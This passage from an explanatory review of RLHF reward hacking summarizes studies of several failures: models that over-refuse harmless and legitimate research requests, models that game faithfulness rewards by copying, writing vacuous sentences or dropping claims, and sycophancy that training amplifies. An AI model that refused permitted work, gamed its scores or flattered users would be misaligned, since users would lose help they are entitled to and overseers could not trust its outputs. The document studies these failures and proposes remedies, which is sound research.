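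The conflict also depended on the size of the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other, systematically scoring the wrong reply higher. Larger models handled mixed data better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

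They suggested that a reward model may first identify the type of request and then apply a different standard to each type, and that larger models would do this better. Adding summarization data did not hurt large reward models at all, so the conflict did not come simply from training one model on two tasks. These results are about reward models, so they don't show that a larger policy trained on the same score would refuse less.

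### What a harmlessness reward model learns

Tanwar and Atanasova used the same public dataset for their 54 small reward models. The table gives more of their results on XSTest, including those for models trained on both kinds of comparison. The last column is calculated from the other two, as the share of unsafe requests for which the model preferred a refusal minus the share of safe requests for which it did.

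| Training data | Prefers refusal when refusing is right | Prefers answer when answering is right | Difference in refusal preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 4 points |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 3 points |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 50 points |

A model that always preferred refusals, or always preferred answers, regardless of the request would have a difference of zero. The models trained on a single quality came close to zero. A policy trained only on the harmlessness models' scores would have almost no incentive to treat safe and unsafe requests differently, since refusing would usually score higher in both cases.

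Tanwar and Atanasova emphasize that the mixed models did worse than the specialists, citing the low *retention* described earlier. On average, the mixed models got right only about 60% of the items that at least one specialist got right. On XSTest, one specialist nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, so between them they get almost every item right. Retention is therefore almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy (86.4% against 86.1% when refusing is right, and 67.7% against 63.9% when answering is right). The mixed models had partly learned to tell the two kinds of request apart, which neither specialist could do, so their retention on XSTest doesn't show that they lost this ability.

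On other tasks, retention ranged from 96% on one set of ordinary comparisons between good and bad answers to 24% on some adversarial comparisons, where the more polished answer fails to follow the instructions. In one of these adversarial sets, the harmlessness models were right 74% of the time and the helpfulness models only 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to deceive. But the harmlessness models were right less than 18% of the time on two sets of ordinary comparisons, so they may just prefer whichever answer seems less helpful, which is the correct choice when the more polished answer doesn't follow the instructions.

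To find the source of the conflict, they selected the 10% of each specialist's neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections. When they set the selected neurons in the harmlessness models to zero, accuracy fell by 27 points on XSTest items where refusing was right and rose by 27 points where answering was right. Those neurons seem to make the model more likely to refuse in general rather than help it recognize danger.

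The shared neurons mattered most in the mixed models. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons specific to one quality lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and checked whether the two changes moved its accuracy in the same direction. They scored agreement from +1 (always the same direction) to −1 (always opposite). The score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two kinds of training use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks the scores were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to conclude much from. The experiment included only eight harmlessness tasks and no large models, which might have room to keep the two qualities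 apart.

### Refusals in recent chat models

*Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the model could safely answer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal in 21 open-weight models, along with how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a large collection of prompts that includes many that sound risky but are harmless.

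| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Refusals can depend on shallow cues. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to help a user create a website featuring "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech".

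Putting more weight on harmlessness could still cause over-refusal, despite the lack of correlation. These models differ in ability and training data as well as in caution, and those differences could hide a trade-off that exists within each model. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench had earlier found that safer models tended to over-refuse more, across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

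The 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 newer models on biology research prompts, mostly about protein design. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at distinguishing risky prompts from harmless ones. It caught no more of the risky prompts, so its extra caution seems to have led it to refuse legitimate research.

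Anthropic's own tests of later models show mixed results. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that in coding tasks related to cybersecurity, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. The Claude Opus 5 card, published a month later, reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Over-refusal was already rare on Anthropic's general tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier model, quotes refusal rates for harmless requests of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. A model can have a rate this low on a general test and still refuse many harmless requests in a specialized field such as virology.

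Some of these refusals come from separate classifiers that developers run alongside the policy to block requests or pass them to another model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch, about 8% of tasks fell back to the older Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). Vals AI, another tester, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its classifiers will still block some benign uses out of caution, but with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the refusals they saw from Anthropic's models reflect the whole service rather than the model alone, because 99.8% of them had the same reason code and seemed to follow a few templates.

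A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a policy has gamed its reward. To prove that, a developer would have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, with any outside filters switched off, as the Qwen team did in the experiment that rewarded only safety.

### Words and topics that toxicity classifiers penalize

A toxicity classifier sees only the text, so a policy can also raise its score by changing what it writes about. Suppose a rewriting system receives "My gay neighbour runs the library", which needs no cleaning up. A biased classifier might give it a harmlessness score of 0.60, and 0.95 without the word "gay". If the shorter version has a similarity of 0.90 to the original, its reward at w = 0.5 is 0.925, compared with 0.80 for leaving the comment alone. In general, dropping a word pays when

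w·(gain in harmlessness) > (1 − w)·(loss of faithfulness)

That is true here for any w above 0.22. The policy would learn to delete the word, and the average harmlessness score would rise even though the comment was never abusive.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, showed how misleading such gains can be. They tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic:

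- *Training-set filtering* removed documents with high toxicity scores before training. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents.
- *Output filtering* generated up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.
- *PPLM* adjusted the model's internal activations during writing, using a small classifier trained on them.

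The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. The table gives the estimated probability that at least one of 25 continuations would score above 0.5.

| Method | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training-set filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
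| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Human raters agreed that the detoxification methods reduced toxicity, so the improvement was partly real. But Perspective API became less reliable as the methods became stronger. With strong detoxification, raters judged most of the continuations that it still rated as very likely toxic to be false positives. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further would mostly have meant removing harmless text.

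The filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups and in some dialects. Its prediction loss was almost the same for sentences about male and female actors before filtering, but higher for sentences about female actors afterwards. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, and its loss rose the most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

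Prediction loss can hide a much bigger change in what a model writes. Suppose an output filter accepts every document with a probability of at least ε. After filtering, each document's probability is its original probability times its chance of acceptance, divided by the overall acceptance rate. Since that rate is at most 1, no document's probability can fall below ε times its original value. For a document of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

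−(log ε)/n

If a filter rejected 99% of texts about women and each text had 100 tokens, the loss would rise by less than 0.05 per token, but the model might write about women almost a hundred times less often. Welbl and colleagues prove a bound of this form and warn that a small loss gap doesn't mean a model has little bias.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar effects with GPT-2. It measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, a method that uses a second language model to steer the first, the bias grew with the strength of detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2's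 perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowdworkers also compared the models' completions of tweets in both dialects. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so identity words appear disproportionately in toxic comments. A classifier can then learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

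Neither of these studies used reinforcement learning, but a policy trained on such a classifier's score would be under the same pressure and could learn to use other words that lower the score.

There is less direct evidence on newer safety classifiers. Al Hasan and Biswas tested chat models and found signs of the same error in their refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused when a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, saying that its reply might be seen as discriminatory. The models' caution did not protect every group equally. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate of any group and model tested. The refusals may have come from biased rewards or from the fine-tuning examples, and the tests cannot separate these causes.

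### Telling a justified refusal from gaming

Refusal is sometimes the best response. If a user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, refusing gets the highest harmlessness score and also prevents harm. Penalizing every refusal would be dangerous, and capping the reward for refusals may have encouraged some of the unsafe responses in the Qwen experiment. To tell whether a particular refusal is gaming, an evaluator has to check whether a useful answer would have been harmful.

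If the harmlessness score were perfectly accurate, refusing a harmless request would gain nothing, because answering it would already earn the maximum score. Needless refusal therefore has two likely causes. The score may be too low for harmless answers on sensitive subjects, or the policy, having learned to refuse harmful requests, may fail to distinguish harmless ones from them.

The second problem hardly shows up in an average harmlessness score. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts are harmful, and a policy refuses nine of those and answers everything else. Its responses are safe 99% of the time. A policy that refused all 100 prompts would reach 100%, but it would withhold 90 useful answers to prevent one more harmful one.

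Weidener and colleagues use a measure called Youden's J, which captures the difference. In its usual form, it is

J = (share of harmful prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

The selective policy scores 0.9 and the policy that refuses everything scores 0. The last column of the XSTest table shows the same formula's results for reward models.

Their benchmark, RefusalBench, makes this comparison with 47 sets of three closely matched prompts. Each set describes the same kind of task for three target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under stricter controls. Weidener and colleagues also checked that the prompts' length and vocabulary did not reveal the risk level. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. The benchmark also includes 15 control prompts that any model should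 refuse, and three models failed to refuse even these.

The J values depend on assuming that models should refuse requests about the controlled proteins, which is debatable. For example, one prompt asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and such a molecule could be the basis of a treatment. A high J shows that a model reacts to the official risk level, but experts would still have to judge whether answering would cause harm.

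Vague answers are harder to count than outright refusals. Half of the 18 frontier models in RefusalBench sometimes hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts, which a simple count of refusals doesn't show. Other responses sound cooperative but leave out what the user needs. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce needless refusals, counts a response as a refusal if it withholds the core information and offers only surface-level advice. A developer who counted only phrases such as "I cannot" would miss those responses and might mistake a more polite policy for a more helpful one.

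Reporting safe answers and refusals separately also helps. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found that GPT-5 gave non-harmful responses more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of those GPT-5 responses were refusals. *UniSAFE* treats this as evidence that refusals matter for safety, which is reasonable for harmful requests. But a model trained only to maximize its rate of non-harmful responses could reach 100% by refusing everything.

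### Paired prompts, fairer classifiers and output scoring

Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that contains the same word reduces the reward for refusing because of that word. Suppose 90% of the training prompts that contain "kill" are harmful, and the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. A policy that refused whenever it saw the word would average 0.90 on these prompts, so learning that "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless would add little. With paired prompts, the same policy would average only 0.50, no better than always answering. It would have to use the rest of the prompt to do better.

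*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests models on pairs of prompts that share a subject but differ in whether the request is harmful. Such pairs need careful checking. One example prompt asks about constitutional problems in Pakistan after a military coup in 2019, but there was no coup that year. A model that pointed this out would be responding well, yet a careless judge might count its response as a refusal. The two prompts in a pair might also differ in length or style, and a policy could learn to detect that difference instead of harmfulness. Testing on pairs from another source would help reveal this.

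Developers can correct a classifier that penalizes harmless words by changing how they train it, but not by pairing prompts. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a classifier to detect toxicity and to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation mentioned in a comment. The separate identity tasks were meant to stop the classifier from treating these mentions as signs of toxicity. The researchers then trained a small GPT-2 model with PPO, using the classifier's toxicity score and a KL penalty.

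Faal and colleagues found that, after toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic continuation out of 20 fell from 0.70 to 0.04. Toxicity also fell in continuations of prompts about every gender, racial and religious group they tested. However, they measured these results with Perspective API, the classifier whose false positives Welbl and colleagues had documented. A model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Islam would also have scored well. To show that the fairer classifier had solved the problem, Faal and colleagues would have needed to check whether the model still wrote about each group and stayed on topic.

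Scoring the output instead of the prompt removes one incentive to refuse, because a safe answer to an alarming question can get a full score. OpenAI's safe-completion training takes this approach. It works only if the scorer can identify safe answers. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models took both the prompt and the response as input, and the ones trained on harmlessness still scored refusals higher almost every time. Toxicity classifiers also score outputs, and they have flagged harmless sentences because of a single word.

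*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a comparison of defences against *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), also found that judging the response increased refusals of safe prompts. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Without any defence, the model refused 12.2% of safe XSTest prompts. A classifier based on the model's internal representation of the prompt left that rate unchanged, one based on its representation of the response raised it noticeably, and combining the two raised it to 15.6%. Both classifiers worked before the model had produced any text, so a judge reading the finished answer might do better. They were also filters rather than rewards, so the effect on a trained policy could differ.

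Developers can also change the refusals that a model learns from. *Refuse without Refusal* compares training examples that contain a statement of refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both. A model that learns to explain why a request is dangerous may be less likely to give a stock refusal to every request that contains an alarming word. But rewarding explanations alone could create another shortcut, because the model could give the same lecture to every sensitive question. A helpfulness score that measures whether the user got any usable information would reduce the reward for that lecture.

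## How the faithfulness score is gamed

Copying the input earns a perfect similarity score, but other faithfulness scores have different weaknesses, and fixing one can open another.

| Faithfulness score | Cheap ways to raise it |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the source | Copy the source |
| Entailment (whether the summary follows from the source) | Copy sentences, or leave out details |
| Share of claims that are supported | Make very few claims, or only obvious ones |
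| Number of expected points covered | Include everything that might count |
| Helpfulness reward model | Agree with the user, or write more |

### Summarizers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early case from OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They trained a reward model on 60,000 choices by human labelers, who each time picked the best of four summaries, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy against that model. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

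Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. Another model, which learned from human-written summaries before the same training, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. When it paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

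Labelers preferred the copying policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They chose the first three sentences of the source over the policy's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was the easiest way to satisfy the labelers. Labelers could also check quickly whether a sentence came from the source, and some may have relied on that instead of judging the whole summary. If so, the policy was exploiting a weakness in the human judgments, and further evaluation by the same labelers would not reveal the problem.

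### Entailment rewards and shorter summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, replaced human preferences with a classifier that estimates whether an article entails a summary. They trained summarizers on BBC news articles with the reward

(1 − α)·log P(entailed) + α·(log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x))

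The second term is a KL penalty whose reference model was trained on human-written summaries. Dividing the objective by 1 − α gives the penalty's usual coefficient, β = α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 at α = 0.2 and 0.11 at α = 0.1. The table shows how the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, changed as the entailment reward's weight increased.

| Measure | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
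| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to human raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Word overlap with the human-written summary (ROUGE-1) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Share of summary words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Salient, according to human raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |

The two trained models also used different sampling temperatures, so α does not explain all of the difference between them. But in a wider comparison, summaries again became shorter as the KL penalty weakened.

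Much of the shortening improved the summaries. The human-written summaries in this dataset often contain details that the article doesn't mention, and the starting model had learned to invent such details. But the policy also learned to be less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's decision changed during training. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime behind two arrests. In another 13, it had used broader wording, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

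The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the human-written ones. The larger models had the same KL setting but hardly changed the length of their summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger reference model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty does more to keep summaries informative.

Human raters were much stricter than the classifier, partly because they were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. The remaining errors were mostly names, numbers and job titles that the article did not give. Since the classifier accepted most summaries with these errors, further training on its score would not have corrected them.

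### Copying from retrieved documents

Many chat systems answer questions by first retrieving relevant passages. A common faithfulness reward for such systems is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker model finds supported by the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why this reward encourages copying. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copies, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself. The reward is then

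R = s_a + ρ·(s_c − s_a)

Before training, on a set of factual questions called ASQA, the checker rated as supported 95.8% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. Switching from writing every sentence to copying every sentence would raise a model's reward from 0.847 to 0.958 without making it any better at writing supported sentences.

The checker's higher scores for copied sentences were justified. In a separate dataset, human annotators found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. But a copied sentence gets its accuracy from the source, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to summarize or combine passages reliably.

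The next table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA after training on this reward. A *vacuous* sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's response.

| Training | Reward | Length in words | Refusals | Words copied | Vacuous sentences | Expected answers |
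|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 73.5 | 6.1% | 38.8% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 13.7 | 0.0% | 72.8% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 36.9 | 64.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 55.7 | 1.7% | 53.4% | 16.9% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO got close to the maximum reward with short, mostly copied answers. Llama-3.1-8B learned a different exploit, writing sentences such as "A film was made." These earned a reward of 99.8 but gave only 0.5% of the expected answers.

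Each defence in the table stopped one exploit and encouraged another. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would only reduce the exploit and the reward gain together, because the optimal policy still shifts probability toward outputs with higher R.

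The copy penalty subtracted enough for each copied word to cancel the advantage of copying. The model then refused 64.5% of questions, but its reward stayed at 92.0, so the checker must have counted most refusals as supported. Across all the models and question sets, nearly half of the refusals under this method were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

DPO increased copying even when Pham and colleagues used only training pairs in which both answers copied about equally. One likely reason is that the checker also favours close paraphrase. Among sentences that models wrote themselves, it marked 91% as supported in the third with wording closest to the passages, and 75% in the third with wording furthest from them.

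### Credit for sentences the model writes itself

GRPO adds to the problem by giving every token of an answer the same advantage. If an answer scores well, GRPO reinforces its copied sentences along with its original ones. Pham and colleagues' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately:

- A sentence earns 0 if at least half its words belong to five-word sequences that also appear in the passages.
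- A vacuous sentence also earns 0.
- Any other sentence earns max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5), where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it.

The last formula gives 0 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1, so the policy earns more credit by writing sentences that the checker scores with high confidence. ASC then subtracts the mean credit from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation, with both computed over all sentences in all sampled answers to the same question.

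Suppose GRPO samples two answers of three sentences each. Both contain two original sentences that the passages clearly support. The third sentence is a copy in the first answer and an unsupported claim in the second. The ordinary rewards are 1 and 0.67, so GRPO gives every sentence in the first answer an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second −1. This reinforces the copy and discourages the two good sentences in the second answer. ASC gives all four good sentences +0.71, and gives the copy and the unsupported claim −1.41.

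The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over five question sets, three of which were not used in training. A separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, measured the errors. The sentence reward scores how well each sentence is supported, but it also rewards copied and vacuous sentences.

| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
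| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty had the lowest error rate only because the model wrote so little. Across four models and the five question sets, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. It never raised copying, vacuous sentences or refusals by more than three points, and it never cut answers below 85% of their original length. The other three methods did at least one of these things in 55 of 60 cases.

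Human annotators, like the automatic judge, found fewer unsupported sentences after ASC training. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions, the share fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The evidence that ASC improves answers overall is weaker. Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the original model's. Human annotators preferred ASC's answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the original's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

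Both tests for empty credit were useful. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, its error rate on a set of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

ASC does little to encourage refusals. When the passages lacked an answer, the original model mostly refused, but after ASC training it answered most of those questions. In 181 such cases, the judge usually preferred the refusal. A developer who combined ASC with a harmlessness score would probably need to reward justified refusals separately. The copy test also compares only words, so a close paraphrase passes, although the ASC-trained model wrote fewer near-copies than the original in 17 of 20 cases. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and Pham and colleagues trained each model only once with each competing method.

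### Scores that favour short answers

Another common faithfulness score is *precision*, the share of a response's claims that are correct or supported. A response with a single supported claim scores 100%, while a response with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 90%, even though it gives the reader nine times as many supported claims.

If a response has F supported claims out of T, adding another claim raises its expected precision only if the new claim's probability of being supported is above F/T. Once every claim is supported, adding another cannot raise the score, and adding a doubtful one lowers it on average, so the safest strategy is to make only one claim.

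*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reduces this incentive by using F/(T + 1) instead. A response with one supported claim out of one then scores 0.50, and a response with nine out of ten scores 0.82. If a response has a single supported claim, adding a second raises the expected score when the second is more than 50% likely to be supported. The paper also tests a bonus for detail, λ·log(1 + F), and a bonus of μ = 0.1 when a judge prefers the response to one from the starting model. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last column, GPT-4o compares each response with the starting model's.

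| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| F/(T + 1) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail bonus, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With judge's bonus | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both bonuses, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| With both bonuses, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The detail bonus raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but it made the answers worse because the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The judge's bonus reduced this problem, but the problem returned when the detail bonus was large.

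*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward for long answers, which was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.90 on average and an answer with ten scores 0.35. The paper also subtracted up to 0.2 from answers with little information, but the one-claim answer would still average 0.70 after the full penalty.

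When asked for biographies, Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 5.2, while the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. Correct claims fell from about 4.8 per answer to 2.7, so the model dropped true claims along with false ones. A version that also had the model summarize its reasoning for the evaluator did better, with about 6.1 correct claims. But when the model answered from a supplied document, both versions reduced supported claims from about 7 to 4.

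Wang and colleagues call overly brief answers reward hacking and tried two remedies. The first rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, which produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy. The second rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the starting model's, but it did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Their evaluation counts a refusal with no claims as fully correct, so a rise in accuracy can partly reflect more refusals. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography requests.

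How an evaluation scores such empty answers can decide which method looks best. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, on questions with short reference answers gave very short responses to every kind of request. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 before retraining, yet they had the highest precision of all the methods. On more general factual requests, its precision was 10.1% if responses without claims counted as zero and 78.1% if the evaluation left them out.

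None of the five methods substantially improved on the original model in this comparison. The reward in one of them, Chen and colleagues' method, encouraged supported but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of the biographies it produced. Amatya and colleagues gave this method only a tenth of its published training and trained each method once, so the comparison suggests that the original gains are hard to reproduce but does not show that they were false. Another method, KnowRL, made the model write longer and less precise biographies.

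Some rewards count how many expected points an answer covers, so they measure recall instead of precision. A model can game these in the opposite way, by including everything so that its answer covers more of the points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports such gaming and counters it by also requiring each part of a response to be necessary and correct.

### Agreement and padding

A helpfulness reward model learns what human raters tend to prefer, which can include agreement with their opinions. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on reward models fitted to human preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its chat models,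 because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the probability of agreeing changes by

p·(1 − p)·(M_agree − M_correct)/Z

Here p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, and M_agree and M_correct are the averages of e^(R/β) over its agreeing answers and its correcting answers. Z is the same normalizing constant as before. The optimal policy therefore agrees more often than the reference model whenever M_agree is larger than M_correct. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.1 higher than every correcting one. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the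 optimal policy would agree 2.7% of the time.

Training can increase agreement even when correcting answers score higher on average. Suppose correcting answers all score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.4 and the other 10% score 0.9, for an average of 0.45. At β = 1, training slightly reduces agreement. At β = 0.1, the few high-scoring agreeing answers dominate the exponential average, and training increases agreement. A developer who compares only average scores could miss this increase.

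Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward models often scored agreement with the user higher. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. In the example with a constant gap, that penalty is 0.1. Applying it well requires knowing when the user is wrong, since penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true beliefs.

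Padding a summary can also raise the score a judge gives it. In Roit and colleagues' comparison on Reddit posts, an earlier summarizer trained on human preferences wrote summaries averaging 37.1 tokens, while one trained on human-written summaries averaged 27.7. The classifier classified about 94% of each model's summaries as supported. The two were different models, so the preference reward may not explain the whole difference in length.

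Pham and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language-model judges also favour longer answers. They told their judge that length had no merit in itself, and it preferred the padded version in only 15.5% of 200 test pairs. So careful instructions can reduce this bias, at least when the padding is as obvious as a restated sentence. Pham and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the judge's score would learn subtler ways to pad.

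### When harmlessness counts too

None of these experiments trained a policy on a faithfulness score and a harmlessness score together, so we can only infer how the exploits would behave under both. A harmlessness score should discourage copying a harmful input, such as the insult about the library, because the copy is just as harmful.

On harmless inputs, the harmlessness score does not discourage copying. Suppose a model answers a question from an encyclopedia article. A copied answer and an original one might both score 1.00 for harmlessness, so copying would be rewarded as much as before. This may not matter for a rewriting system, since copying a harmless comment is the right response, but it remains a problem for summaries or answers in the model's own words.

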